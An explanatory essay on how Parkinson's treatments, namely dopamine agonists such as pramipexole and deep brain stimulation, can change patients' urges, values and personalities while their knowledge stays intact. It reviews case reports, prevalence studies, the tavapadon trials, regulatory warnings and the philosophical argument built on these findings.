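# How drugs and brain stimulation change what people want while leaving what they know

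## The cases, the brain systems behind them and the argument drawn from them

Parkinson's disease is a progressive movement disorder caused by the death of brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger. Doctors treat it with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine and, in some patients, with electrodes that stimulate structures deep in the brain. Both treatments can change what people want as well as how they move. Some patients start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex in ways that are out of character, and some of them can still describe their situation reasonably well. These cases suggest that, in minds generally, what someone cares about can change while what they know stays the same, even though both depend on the same interconnected brain tissue.

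In a hypothetical case, a 63-year-old man starts taking pramipexole for Parkinson's disease. Before taking the drug, he visited a casino about four times a year and went home when he reached his limit. Two months after starting it, he goes several times a week, and he eventually loses his savings. He can give the odds on every game he plays and say what the losses will do to his wife, but he keeps going back. His neurologist takes him off the drug, and within days he no longer feels the urge to gamble.

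This man is a composite, based mostly on "George" in Psychiatric News' *Do Dopamine Agonists Spark Gambling Compulsion?* George kept gambling even when he "logically knew it was time to quit", and two days after he stopped his drug the longing went "like a light switch being turned off". The lost savings come from Jean-Michel, a French patient in AFP's *Pour les malades de Parkinson, le délicat sujet des effets secondaires*, who made as many as 500 payments a month, of 50 to 100 euros each, on phone games. The recital of the odds comes from neither man. It is stipulated because George's words show only that he knew he should stop, and a person can know that while badly overrating his chances.

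Dodd, Klos and colleagues (2005), in *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease*, described eleven such patients, including George, and found seventeen more in the literature. Pramipexole was the drug in 19 of the 28 cases. The urge to gamble stopped in all eight of their own patients they could follow up, after the pat 

ient cut down or stopped the drug. Twenty-eight cases without a comparison group prove little, but later surveys have made the link hard to doubt. Clinicians now use the term impulse control disorder (ICD) for repeated, harmful gambling, sexual behaviour, buying or eating that the person fails to hold back. The largest survey cited in *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* found an ICD in 14% of Parkinson's patients.

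### Dopamine and the drugs that stand in for it

Parkinson's patients have already lost about 60 to 80% of their dopamine-producing cells by the time tremor and stiffness appear, according to AbbVie (2026), a drug company with a newly approved treatment. Most of these cells are in the midbrain. Those in the substantia nigra send fibres to the upper part of the striatum, a large structure below the cortex, and are needed for voluntary movement. Cells in the neighbouring ventral tegmental area send fibres to the nucleus accumbens (a lower part of the striatum that has more to do with motivation), the amygdala, the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. *Dopaminergic reward system*, a short review, uses the name "mesocorticolimbic system" for these connections, which most people call "the reward system".

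The striatum is the main entrance to a set of loops. It receives signals from nearly every part of the cortex, which then pass through several smaller nuclei to the thalamus and back to the cortex. The last nuclei before the thalamus steadily inhibit it, so few actions start by default. One route out of the striatum lifts this inhibition and lets an action go ahead. Another strengthens it and runs through the subthalamic nucleus (STN), a small structure that also receives signals directly from the cortex and probably works as a fast brake. Dopamine favours action on both routes by exciting the striatal cells that release movement and quieting those that suppress it. Without dopamine, the inhibitory route dominates and the patient struggles to begin a step. Loops for movement, planning and motivation run side by side through these nuclei and lie within millimetres of one another in the STN,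 so a treatment meant for movement can easily affect the other two.

The brain converts levodopa, the main drug treatment for Parkinson's disease, into dopamine. The surviving dopamine cells can store some of it and release it more or less when they normally would. Dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole instead activate dopamine receptors directly, whatever the dopamine cells are doing. They do this wherever the right receptors occur, including in regions involved in reward, which Reis (2026), in *New Parkinson's drug approved in the US*, offers as part of the explanation for compulsive behaviour. The disease also tends to damage the movement pathway earlier and more severely than the reward pathway, so a dose that restores normal movement may raise activity in the reward system well above normal.

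Dopamine receptors come in five types. D1 and D5 make up the D1-like family, and D2, D3 and D4 the D2-like family. The older agonists act mainly on D2-like receptors and bind most strongly to D3. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts the preference for D3 over D2 at about 100-fold for pramipexole and 25-fold for ropinirole. Dodd and colleagues suspected D3 because it occurs mainly in the limbic system, the brain regions most involved in emotion and motivation. *Binding of Pramipexole to Extrastriatal Dopamine D2/D3 Receptors in the Human Brain* also lists the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens as rich in D3. But D3 is somewhat less concentrated in the limbic system than "mainly" implies. *Dopamine D1, D2, D3 Receptors, Vesicular Monoamine Transporter Type-2 (VMAT2)*, which measured receptors in the brains of elderly people after death,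 found D3 denser in the accumbens than in the rest of the striatum, but also spread widely through the striatum and beyond.

Tavapadon, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in September 2026, gives a rough test of the D3 idea. It is the first approved agonist to select D1-like receptors over D2 and D3 (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*), so if D3 is responsible for ICDs, tavapadon should cause few of them. In one trial of about six months, the ICD rate was 1% on tavapadon and 0% on placebo, according to Practical Neurology's *Tavapadon for Early Parkinson Disease Shows Improvements in Motor and Daily Function*. With about 150 people on the drug, that is one or two patients. This mildly supports the D3 account, but six months is short (Jean-Michel was diagnosed in 2017 and began gambling in 2023), and none of the main trials compared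 tavapadon with an older agonist. AbbVie also still warns of "unusual urges", though this may reflect caution about the whole class of drugs more than anything that happened in the trials. A D1 drug is also not purely a movement drug, since *Dopamine Receptors and Parkinson's Disease* places D1-like receptors in the amygdala and hippocampus too.

Brain scans don't fit very well with the idea that an agonist simply turns the reward system up. Béreau, Krack and colleagues (2019), in *Neurobiology and clinical features of impulse control failure in Parkinson’s disease*, review imaging work, some of it their own, in which a single dose of pramipexole weakened the response of healthy volunteers' striatum to winning in a gambling task. Their explanation is that some D2 and D3 receptors sit on the dopamine cells themselves and regulate their output, so that when a drug activates these receptors,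 the cells release less dopamine. The fact that a drug stimulates dopamine receptors is therefore not enough to explain why it makes gambling more attractive.

### What a brain stimulator does

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon places a battery-powered stimulator under the skin of the chest and runs leads from it to electrodes in structures below the cortex, often the STN in Parkinson's disease. The device delivers current continuously. Clinicians can change the strength, frequency and width of the pulses from outside the body, or switch the current off. How the current helps is still unclear. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes one hypothesis, that the current inhibits the cells around the electrode much as a small lesion would, but only while it flows.

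DBS is unusually useful as evidence because doctors can ask the same patient the same question with the stimulator on and with it off, sometimes only hours apart, whereas many drugs take far longer to clear. Meier and D'Sa call a difference between the two answers an on/off discrepancy. Their fictional example is Ruth, who has bowel cancer and a stimulator that lowers her mood. She understands both treatments on offer equally well whether the current is on or off, but she finds the riskier, potentially life-prolonging operation intolerable with the current on and feels able to face it with the current off. Because Ruth is fictional, her case shows what a clear discrepancy would look like but not how often one occurs, although Meier and D'Sa do point to real changes in risk aversion among Parkinson's patients with DBS. Switching the stimulator off also doesn't fully return a patient to her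 earlier state, because the electrodes leave scars, slower changes in the tissue may persist, and she remembers her first answer.

### The argument and where it might fail

Knowing means holding accurate beliefs about one's situation, one's acts and their consequences. Caring means being moved to act for something, and it includes both urges and values, which can differ. An urge is a felt pull towards an act, whether or not the person approves of it. A value is what a person, on reflection, judges worth pursuing and wants to be guided by. A man who despises himself as he drives to the casino has an urge that conflicts with his values. In the broad sense, he cares about both the game and the money.

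The argument then goes:

1. First premise: the treatment changed what the person cares about.
2. Second premise: it left what the person knows intact.
3. Third premise: the brain is an integrated system, in which knowledge and motives arise from shared, interacting parts, with no separate store of goals.
4. Conclusion: caring can be changed apart from knowing in an integrated system.

The conclusion is only about what can happen, so one good case would be enough, even if most patients on dopamine agonists never gamble. But that case must show both a change in what the patient cares about and intact knowledge, in the same patient at the same time. A composite case doesn't meet this requirement, because it combines the urge from one report with the lucidity from another.

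On balance, the first premise looks fairly safe if it is about urges, but it is much less clear whether the drugs change anyone's values. One alternative explanation is that George may have wanted to gamble all along and lost the ability to hold back. Béreau and colleagues suggest that ICDs might reflect an imbalance between craving a reward and being able to suppress the behaviour. In the imaging work they review, pramipexole weakened the connection between the accumbens and a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in control. But weaker self-control is probably not the full explanation, because it does not easily explain an urge that seems to have been absent before. "Derrick", another of Dodd's patients, had never gambled before he took an agonist, then lost $5,000 online within a few months. An explanation based on learning is harder to dismiss. Dopamine normally rises after an unexpected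 reward and falls when an expected one fails to arrive, and Zhang and colleagues report that patients with ICDs learn less from bad outcomes and respond more to good ones. Someone who learns little from losses might keep gambling without any new desire to gamble.

The learning account also casts doubt on the second premise, because a person who learns too little from losses will probably come to believe false things about what the next bet is worth. Zhang and colleagues say that these patients tend to underestimate the harm that follows. Patients may also lack insight, meaning that they don't recognise that their behaviour has changed, that it does harm or that the treatment may be the cause. In Psychiatric Times' *dopamine agonists pathologic gambling and parkinson disease*, a clinician named Friedman describes gamblers who don't find their behaviour strange, don't see it as a problem and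 don't connect it with the drug. The same article raises the possibility that the gambling is a symptom of mania, which could also distort judgement. In Jean-Michel's case, a psychiatrist eventually connected his behaviour with the treatment. DBS can impair decision-making more obviously. Meier and D'Sa describe a real patient whose ability to make decisions collapsed so badly when his stimulator was turned on that he had to enter a psychiatric hospital. With it off, he was competent but severely disabled, and he chose to have it switched on again. The second premise is therefore probably false as a claim about patients in general, but the argument needs it to hold only for some.

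Anatomy gives the third premise some support. Béreau and colleagues object that calling the accumbens and its dopamine supply "the reward system" understates how many areas guide behaviour towards goals. In their model, the accumbens combines signals from frontal and limbic regions, and dopamine adjusts how much each contributes. This does not rule out something like a goal module, a distinct component that one could change without changing the rest, since a component can have many connections and still do a specialised job. The premises are also in tension, because the more cleanly a treatment changes caring without affecting knowledge, the more reason there is to suspect that the brain keeps the two separate.

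Even if all the premises hold, being able to change what someone wants doesn't mean being able to do it precisely. The gambling was an unintended effect. The same class of drug leaves most patients' pursuits unchanged, and six of Dodd's eleven gamblers also developed strong desires to eat, drink, have sex or buy things to excess. Zhang and colleagues' list of rarer results includes a man who got seven tattoos in six months and planned five more. A neurologist can withdraw the drug and often see the urge fade, but this doesn't let them choose beforehand what a patient will come to want.

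## Compulsive gambling, sex and spending on dopamine agonists

The first premise is true only if the treatment itself changed what patients care about. Some people start gambling in their sixties without taking any drug, and Parkinson's disease damages circuits involved in motivation, so patients taking an agonist could be gambling for reasons unrelated to the drug.

Doctors first reported pathological gambling in Parkinson's patients on dopamine drugs in 2000, according to the review *The role of dopamine in risk taking* (Clark and Dagher, 2014). They had known since the 1980s that a few patients became addicted to levodopa. Both findings were surprising because Parkinson's patients have a reputation for being cautious, rigid and introverted, and tend to have smoked and drunk less than other people before they fell ill.

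### What patients start to do

According to Zhang and colleagues, patients with an impulse control disorder usually enjoy the behaviour at the time, even though they have less control over it. Clinicians diagnose pathological gambling when a patient has at least four listed signs, which include betting growing sums, becoming irritable when cutting down and lying about gambling. Hypersexuality can mean constant sexual thoughts, heavy use of pornography, visits to prostitutes or exhibitionism. Binge eaters eat large amounts of food without being able to stop, and gain a harmful amount of weight. Compulsive buyers often end up in debt.

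Two related problems fit the argument less well. Punding, a term first used for the behaviour of chronic amphetamine users, is long, aimless, repetitive activity, such as handling or sorting the same objects for hours. Someone who is punding certainly has an urge to act, but it is hard to say what they want, so punding is a poor example of a change in what a person cares about. In dopamine dysregulation syndrome, patients compulsively take far more of their medication than they need to treat their movement symptoms. This can cause euphoria, aggression, hallucinations and confusion, so these patients are poor evidence for the second premise.

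Patients with this syndrome usually overuse levodopa. Clark and Dagher point out that people rarely take D2 agonists compulsively, even though these drugs promote other addictions. A gambler on pramipexole typically wants to gamble and has no particular craving for pramipexole.

### How common the behaviours are

Published rates of impulse control disorders (ICDs) among patients on dopamine drugs range from 3.5% to 43%, according to Zhang and colleagues, and some newer figures are higher. In the DOMINION study, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) surveyed more than 3,000 patients and recorded who had an ICD at roughly one point in time. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, Tolosa, Ebersbach and colleagues (2021) used an online questionnaire to ask patients in six European countries whether they, or people close to them, thought the patient had a problem with any of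 six behaviours.

Tolosa and colleagues also summarise two studies that followed patients over time. Corvol and colleagues (2018) studied French patients who had none of these behaviours at the start, and specialists interviewed them face to face over five years. In the ICARUS study, researchers checked patients repeatedly over two years. The newest figures, reported by the French drug information publisher Vidal, come from an online survey that the patient association France Parkinson ran between July and September 2025.

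| Study | People | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINION | Over 3,000 patients | ICDs present at the time | About 14% |
| ICARUS | Over 1,000 patients | ICDs and related behaviours present at each check | 27–29% |
| Corvol and colleagues | Over 300 patients | New cases at any time in five years | 46% |
| PRISM | 861 patients | At least one of six behaviours, self-reported | About 45% |
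| France Parkinson | 6,832 patients or relatives | ICDs, self-reported | 37% |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. The six behaviours in PRISM included spending too much time on hobbies (14.7% of respondents) and taking too much medication (9.4%), neither of which is an ICD in the narrow sense. Binge eating was the most common at 23.2%, followed by shopping at 15.1%, and 11.7% reported hypersexuality. Gamblers dominate the case reports but are a minority of the people affected. Only 4.2% of PRISM respondents reported gambling, and Clark and Dagher give a range of 1.7 to 6.1% in Parkinson's disease, compared with a lifetime rate of about 0.9 to 2.5% in the general public.

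The difference between point prevalence and cumulative incidence matters at least as much. A man who gambles compulsively in his second year of treatment and has stopped by his third counts toward a five-year total, but a survey in his fourth year will miss him. The rate in ICARUS barely changed over two years (29%, 29%, then 27%), probably because about as many patients were stopping as starting. That is compatible with nearly half of patients being affected at some time within five years.

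Self-reporting could make the rates too high or too low. PRISM recruited mainly through patient groups, and its respondents were probably younger and better educated than most patients. People who have had an ICD may also be keener to answer a survey about side effects, but some patients hide the behaviour or don't recognise it. The published figures from the French survey also seem inconsistent. AFP, which cautions that the survey isn't a scientific study, reports that between 37% and 68% of people were affected, depending on how many treatments they took. Vidal gives 37% as the figure for all respondents, but an overall average can't normally equal the lowest group's rate.

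### Evidence that the drugs are the cause

In DOMINION, patients taking a dopamine agonist had 2.72 times the odds of having an ICD. If 7% of patients not taking an agonist had an ICD, for example, this ratio would mean that about 17% of those taking one did. In PRISM, all six behaviours were more common among people on agonists than among people who had never taken one, although Tolosa and colleagues ran no statistical tests. Neither comparison by itself shows how much the drug contributes. Doctors prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to ICDs whatever they take, so some of the difference in a simple comparison is due to age.

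Changing the drug in the same patient helps separate its effects from those of the disease. Clark and Dagher cite work by Mamikonyan and colleagues in which patients stopped gambling after doctors lowered the agonist and raised levodopa enough to control movement equally well. Neither the disease nor movement control explains why they stopped, because the patients still had the disease and their movement was still controlled. Zhang and colleagues' list of rare cases includes a 63-year-old man who developed an urge to smoke on pramipexole. The urge disappeared when he came off the drug and returned when he switched to ropinirole, another agonist. This is only one patient, but the timing makes coincidence unlikely.

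Levodopa carries less risk than the agonists, but doctors have reported impulse control disorders in patients taking high doses of levodopa alone. Among patients on an agonist, adding levodopa raises the odds of these disorders by about 50%.

The evidence on dose is surprisingly mixed. In one multicentre study that Zhang and colleagues cite, patients on higher doses of agonist had no more ICDs than those on lower doses, but patients on higher doses of levodopa did have more. With rotigotine, an agonist in a skin patch, ICDs appeared to become more frequent as the dose rose. Some patients react to small doses, and doctors tend to cut the dose once a problem appears, and both would hide a real effect of dose in a survey. The effect of treatment length is clearer. In the French survey, the rate of ICDs reached 51% among people treated for more than ten years, which fits how late Jean-Michel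 began gambling.

Perhaps the best evidence against blaming Parkinson's disease is that people without it also develop these behaviours on dopamine agonists. Doctors also prescribe the drugs for restless legs syndrome, which causes an unpleasant urge to move the legs, and for prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland that makes too much of the hormone prolactin. Clark and Dagher cite reports of the same behaviours in both groups, and in people taking agonists for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Zhang and colleagues also discuss aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that partly activates dopamine receptors. Some patients began to gamble while taking it and stopped gambling completely when they came off it.

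Untreated Parkinson's patients seem to be about as impulsive and compulsive as healthy people. Even so, 17.5% of patients in one study screened positive for an impulse control disorder before they took any dopamine drug, so some of the cases that surveys find among treated patients would have occurred without the drugs.

This evidence makes it very likely that agonists cause many ICDs, though it can't show that the drug caused any particular patient's gambling. Valérie Mesnage, a Paris neurologist, told AFP that the drugs can restart an "élan vital", a zest for life, that younger patients have lost, and that this can then go too far. Clark and Dagher cite evidence that fits her account. Parkinson's patients take fewer risks than healthy people, and long-term treatment with agonists, especially at high doses, reverses this.

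### Why the drugs affect some patients and not others

At any given time, most patients on an agonist have no impulse control disorder (ICD), but many develop one over several years. In Corvol's study, 52% of the patients who had ever taken an agonist developed at least one.

The risk is highest for people who fell ill young, have had problems with alcohol, drugs or gambling (or have relatives who have), are depressed or anxious, or were already impulsive and fond of novelty. Most of these factors also predict gambling and addiction in people without Parkinson's disease. Mesnage says she and her colleagues sometimes refuse to prescribe an agonist, typically to younger men who drink, smoke and already gamble a little. Men more often become hypersexual, while women more often binge eat or shop compulsively. This suggests that the drug usually strengthens tendencies a person already has, though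 these may not have been visible, as with Derrick, who had never gambled before.

Genes contribute to the risk. Zhang and colleagues describe a study by Kraemmer and colleagues in which adding genetic variants to clinical information improved predictions of who would develop an ICD by 11 to 16%. The most useful variants were in genes for an opioid receptor, a serotonin receptor and an enzyme that helps make dopamine. But Zhang and colleagues don't regard variants in dopamine genes as the strongest risk factors.

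Clark and Dagher propose that only some patients develop ICDs on these drugs because dopamine signalling in the reward system has survived better in those patients, so a dose set for movement overstimulates that system more. Some of the evidence comes from PET scans with a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for D2-like receptors, so less tracer binds when the brain releases more dopamine. When patients with ICDs gambled or saw pictures of food, money or sex, tracer binding in the lower striatum fell further than in other patients. In another study, patients with a gambling problem had fewer of the receptors through which dopamine cells reduce their own output, so an agonist may suppress these cells less than it does in other patients.

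The weakness in this account is that the researchers scanned people who already had an ICD, and months of gambling might themselves change how the brain responds to gambling. One study found signs of higher resting dopamine levels in affected patients, but a similar study failed to replicate this. The scans therefore don't establish that these patients' brains were different before they took the drug, although this is plausible.

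### The D3 hypothesis and tavapadon

The idea that agonists cause ICDs mainly through D3 receptors is based on several findings. Pramipexole and ropinirole bind strongly to these receptors, as does aripiprazole, and some studies link variants of the D3 gene to ICDs.

None of this separates D3 from D2, because all three drugs act on both. Clark and Dagher argue that stimulating the D2-like family, rather than D3 in particular, is sufficient, partly because an agonist that acts constantly on D2 receptors would hide the brief dips in dopamine that normally follow a loss. "Sufficient" is too strong if it means that the drug alone is enough, since many patients take an agonist without developing an ICD, and Clark and Dagher also give a large role to individual vulnerability. Rotigotine, which is given as a patch, seems to cause fewer ICDs than oral agonists, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that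 this is because the patch keeps the amount of drug in the blood steadier. If so, the risk depends on how the drug is delivered as well as on which receptors it acts on.

Tavapadon is a partial agonist at D1 and D5, so it activates these receptors less strongly than dopamine does, even when it occupies all of them. It does not activate D2 or D3, so a low rate of ICDs would fit either account, but trials of the drug can test whether ICDs depend on the D2-like family at all.

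The tavapadon trials have produced very few cases. *Fixed-Dose Tavapadon for Early Parkinson Disease* (2026) reports the first trial, which randomly assigned 529 people with early disease to 5 mg, 15 mg or placebo for 27 weeks. The ICD rate was 1.1% (two people) on the lower dose and 0.6% (one person) on the higher one, according to Parkinson's News Today's *AAN 2025*. In the second trial, with 304 people, the 1% rate corresponds to one or two cases. *Tavapadon for Parkinson's Disease* (Tice, Winn and colleagues, 2026), a draft review for an independent US institute that assesses treatments, found no cases in the placebo groups in early disease. That makes four or five cases among about 500 people on the drug and none among about 330 on placebo. If the drug had no effect, chance alone would put all the cases in the tavapadon groups roughly 8 to 14% of the time. The results are therefore compatible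 with either a small risk or none.

If the 52% over five years in Corvol's study built up at a constant rate, an older agonist would cause a problem in about 7% of patients in the first six months, or around 35 people in trials of this size. Four or five is far fewer, but the comparison is very rough. Corvol's specialists interviewed patients specifically about these behaviours, whereas the trials recorded ICDs as adverse events, which probably misses milder cases. In the second trial, 24% of the people on tavapadon also dropped out because of side effects, so many took it for much less than six months.

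Tice and colleagues note that ICDs seem to accumulate steadily over several years on the older drugs, so short trials could hide either a later rise on tavapadon or a real advantage over its predecessors. They call the evidence comparing tavapadon with the older agonists "promising but inconclusive". A longer study, TEMPO-4, followed people for more than a year but, as Ciccone points out, had no control group. *Tavapadon as Adjunctive Treatment for Parkinson Disease* (2026) describes a third trial, in which 507 patients took tavapadon or placebo on top of levodopa. Results from this group matter to doctors but help less with the receptor question, because the dopamine that the brain makes from levodopa acts on D2 and D3 anyway.

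The US label warns of compulsive gambling and shopping. AbbVie warns about urges with tavapadon itself, not only with the older drugs. If longer studies confirm that tavapadon caused even a few cases of impulse control disorders in people taking no other dopamine drug, that would be evidence against the idea that these disorders require direct stimulation of D2 or D3 receptors. So far, the trials are consistent with the view that most of the risk comes from stimulating D2-like receptors, but they don't show whether D2 or D3 matters more.

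### Warnings and court cases

Regulators treat the link as established. On 7 May 2026 the French medicines agency, ANSM, warned that impulse control disorders (ICDs) can appear at any dose and at any point in treatment, even after several years, and can develop without the patient noticing. According to Vidal, the agency told doctors and pharmacists to inform patients and their families, and to ask regularly about changes in behaviour. The warning also covers people who take these drugs for restless legs or high prolactin. In the United States, the FDA has required clearer ICD warnings on some agonists but turned down two petitions for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, according to Pink Sheet's *Dopamine Agonists*.

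AFP reports that in March 2026 a French court found against GSK, which sells ropinirole as Requip, for failing to inform a patient who went on to develop several impulse disorders. The ruling was about what GSK told people, so it adds little to the medical evidence. In a 2021 case, a French court held that a man on Requip who had tortured cats was not criminally responsible because of the drug's part in his behaviour. That could mean that the drug impaired his judgement or that he understood what he was doing and couldn't stop. Only the second would support the argument that the drug changes what people want while leaving what they know.

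## Changes of personality and priorities under deep brain stimulation

Researchers usually describe the psychological effects of deep brain stimulation (DBS) as changes of "personality". In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) define personality as a person's characteristic and fairly stable patterns of feeling, behaviour, thought and desire. This definition is so broad that someone's personality could change while what they care about stays the same, so a report of "personality change" doesn't by itself support the first premise.

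### What people mean by personality change

The term covers at least four things: shifts in mood, loss of drive, impulsivity and a reordering of what matters to the person.

The best-known mood shift is hypomania, a milder form of mania in which people feel unusually energetic, confident or irritable. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025) report in *Deep Brain Stimulation* that it is often brief, mostly follows stimulation of the front, lower part of the subthalamic nucleus (STN), and usually responds to a change of settings. Wilt and colleagues cite case reports in which stimulation brought on a sudden depression and a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Mania changes what patients pursue, but it is poor evidence that their knowledge stays intact, because it also distorts judgement, as it did in Meier and D'Sa's patient, who had to choose between mania and immobility.

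Apathy, or loss of drive, fits the argument better. An apathetic patient may be able to do something and agree that it is worth doing, but never start. In a study by Baumann-Vogel and colleagues (2020), which Wilt and colleagues include in their review, partners described better relationships after STN stimulation even though the patients had become less active.

Impulsive patients act before they have weighed the consequences. Frank and colleagues (2007) gave patients a computerised task and found that stimulation interfered with the normal tendency to slow down when a choice is difficult, as one would expect if the STN works as a brake. But a patient with a weaker brake may want the same things as before and only act on them sooner.

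A reordering of priorities comes closest to a change in values. *The Lived Experiences of Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (Shahmoon, Smith and Jahanshahi, 2019) reports interviews with ten men who described reappraising their values and their future after STN surgery. But their priorities may have changed because their knowledge did, since a man who can move freely again has also learned something important about what he can do with the rest of his life.

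### Studies of Parkinson's patients before and after surgery

Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, tested 40 patients before surgery and again after three months of STN stimulation. Close relatives of 17 patients filled in an impulsiveness questionnaire both times. Their ratings of the patients' "lack of premeditation", the tendency to act without thinking about the consequences, rose moderately (P = 0.027). The 20 patients who rated themselves on the same questionnaire reported no significant change. Thirty-one patients completed a different questionnaire. Their scores for persistence, the tendency to keep going despite frustration and tiredness, fell from 2.3 to 1.7, and their scores for self-transcendence, which covers spirituality and self-forgetfulness, fell from 3.9 to 3.1.

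Pham and colleagues suggest that relatives notice impulsiveness that patients miss. This is plausible, but the patients' own scores also rose slightly, and overall their ratings didn't differ significantly from their relatives'. The study also had no control group and made 17 before-and-after comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 17. The study found three, none of which would survive the strictest common correction. The results are a reason to look for impulsiveness after surgery, but they don't establish that it occurs.

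Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) studied distress after successful STN surgery, following 29 patients for up to two years. One patient told them, "I do not feel like myself anymore." Pugh (2020) quotes this remark in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* as one of the sources of the ethical debate. According to *Advance care planning in Parkinson's disease*, half of the couples were already in a marital crisis before the operation, and about 42% of the others had one afterwards. The same article describes another study, of 30 patients and 16 spouses, in which couples' satisfaction fell mostly in the first year after surgery.

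We can't tell from these figures how many of the crises the operation caused, because a marriage can fail for many reasons after a decade of serious illness and there was no comparison with similar couples who had no surgery. Agid and colleagues, who reported early interviews with such patients, thought the trouble came from the difficulty of returning to family and working life, not directly from a changed personality.

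*Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (Kubu, Ford and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which patients named the symptoms they most wanted to relieve and the activities they hoped DBS would let them continue, such as working or going to a grandson's football games. Within three months of surgery, most ranked these goals differently. Symptom rankings changed as symptoms improved, with another symptom moving to the top once the worst was under control. Activity rankings changed more subtly, and the changes were unrelated to how much better patients could do the activities. Patients still wanted to work, see their families and contribute in meaningful ways. Kubu and colleagues conclude that DBS did not significantly alter patients' values, as reflected in the activities they preferred.

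This conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. If the new rankings were unrelated to improvement, improvement probably didn't cause them, but the stimulation itself still could have. Wilt and colleagues, a team that includes Kubu, list the same study as showing changes in both directions in how important leisure, social and work goals were. Some of these shifts may be ordinary changes of mind, which a comparison group that ranked its goals twice without surgery would have revealed. Still, the study suggests that a large, general change in what patients value is unlikely.

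*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) is probably the most informative study. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose traits such as humour, sociability or optimism. In 49 pairs, the patient and a care partner, usually a spouse, separately rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and six and twelve months afterwards. The average ratings rose. By the patients' own ratings, 23 had gained at least one standard deviation on some characteristic by six months, and four had lost that much. By their partners' ratings, 21 patients had gained that much and four had lost it.

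The partners' agreement makes it less likely that patients overlooked a decline. But the ratings measure how much a patient displays a characteristic, not how much he values it, and the list of characteristics was fixed before surgery. A man who stayed funny and kind but developed a new obsession with sex could have scored well. Merner and colleagues also asked in general how much patients had changed since the illness began, which might catch such a case, but only crudely. Like Pham and colleagues, they had no control group.

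Wilt and colleagues reviewed the research and found very little evidence that broad traits such as extraversion or novelty-seeking change after DBS. However, most of the studies were too small to detect anything but a strong effect. Far less research has examined goals and values, and most of it measured whether patients could do what they wanted rather than whether they still wanted the same things.

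### Whether better trials could settle the matter

Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argued that the ethical debate about DBS and personality had become a "bubble". Of 64 studies with first-hand data, 21 identified a personality change, and Gilbert and colleagues judged that only eight of these provided significant evidence for one. None of the eight had a control group. Yet philosophers had written many papers that more or less took such changes for granted. Gilbert and colleagues called for larger, more systematic studies with both untreated control groups and control groups given a different treatment. Kubu and colleagues share their worry that exaggerated claims could scare patients away from an operation that would help them.

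In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) accept that the changes are relatively rare and that the ethical debate has given them too much attention. But they object that the trials Gilbert wants may be unable to show whether stimulation causes the changes directly or by relieving the patient's symptoms.

Some results would help decide between these explanations. If patients with a sham stimulator, which delivers no current, reported as many changes as patients with a working one, expectation would be the likely cause. If a patient changed when the current was on and changed back when it was off, with no improvement in symptoms, stimulation would be the likely cause. If the symptoms improved but the patient didn't change, that would count against the idea that relief is enough to cause the change.

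Pugh and colleagues say the relief and the change often appear together and disappear together. Both explanations predict this, so the timing doesn't show which is right. To separate them, researchers would need a comparison group who started out just as ill and improved just as much without DBS. Surgeons often use DBS only after other treatments have failed, so there may be few such people. Destroying the same small area of tissue might help some of them as much, but it can't be undone, and in Parkinson's disease it has more adverse effects and gives less improvement overall. Pugh and colleagues doubt that it would be ethical to give people this operation just to answer the question.

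Their point about the logic seems right, but the question can still be investigated. Pugh and colleagues suggest varying the settings, since newer electrodes let doctors steer the current. If the relief and the personality change then increased and decreased separately, current spreading to neighbouring tissue would be a likely cause of the change. Timing also helps, because adjusting to a new life takes much longer than ten minutes and so can't explain a change that comes and goes as the stimulator is switched on and off. However, relief from tremor can also come and go quickly, and it may well affect how someone feels and what they want to do.

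Pugh and colleagues also think that the cause matters less than whether the change is good or bad for the patient. That may be true in medical ethics, but the cause matters a lot for the argument about caring and knowing. If a man stops wanting to spend every evening with his wife because he has learned he can travel alone again, his knowledge changed first and his priorities followed. That is an ordinary change of mind and wouldn't support the argument.

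### Four possible causes

Direct stimulation best explains hypomania, because hypomania depends on where the current goes and usually responds to a change of settings. It also best explains some of the stranger experiences patients describe in interviews. One patient in an earlier study by Gilbert's group, quoted by Kubu and colleagues, said "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me", and blamed a change of settings made that day. Kubu and colleagues regard this as a side effect rather than a change of personality, because it was temporary and fixable. That distinction is reasonable for doctors, but even a temporary change in what someone cares about would be enough for the argument.

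Reduced medication probably explains some of the apathy. Doctors usually cut patients' dopamine drugs once stimulation is working. In Pham's study, the total dose fell by almost half, and the number of patients taking a dopamine agonist fell from 37 to 18 out of 40. Dopamine drugs can relieve apathy, and Wilt and colleagues cite evidence that apathy tends to increase when doctors reduce them after successful DBS. The drop in persistence that Pham found could therefore result from the reduced medication. The increase in impulsiveness is harder to explain this way, since taking fewer agonists should make patients less impulsive. For this reason, Pham and colleagues argue that stimulation was probably responsible, perhaps together with the remaining drugs, and their reasoning is sound if the increase was real.

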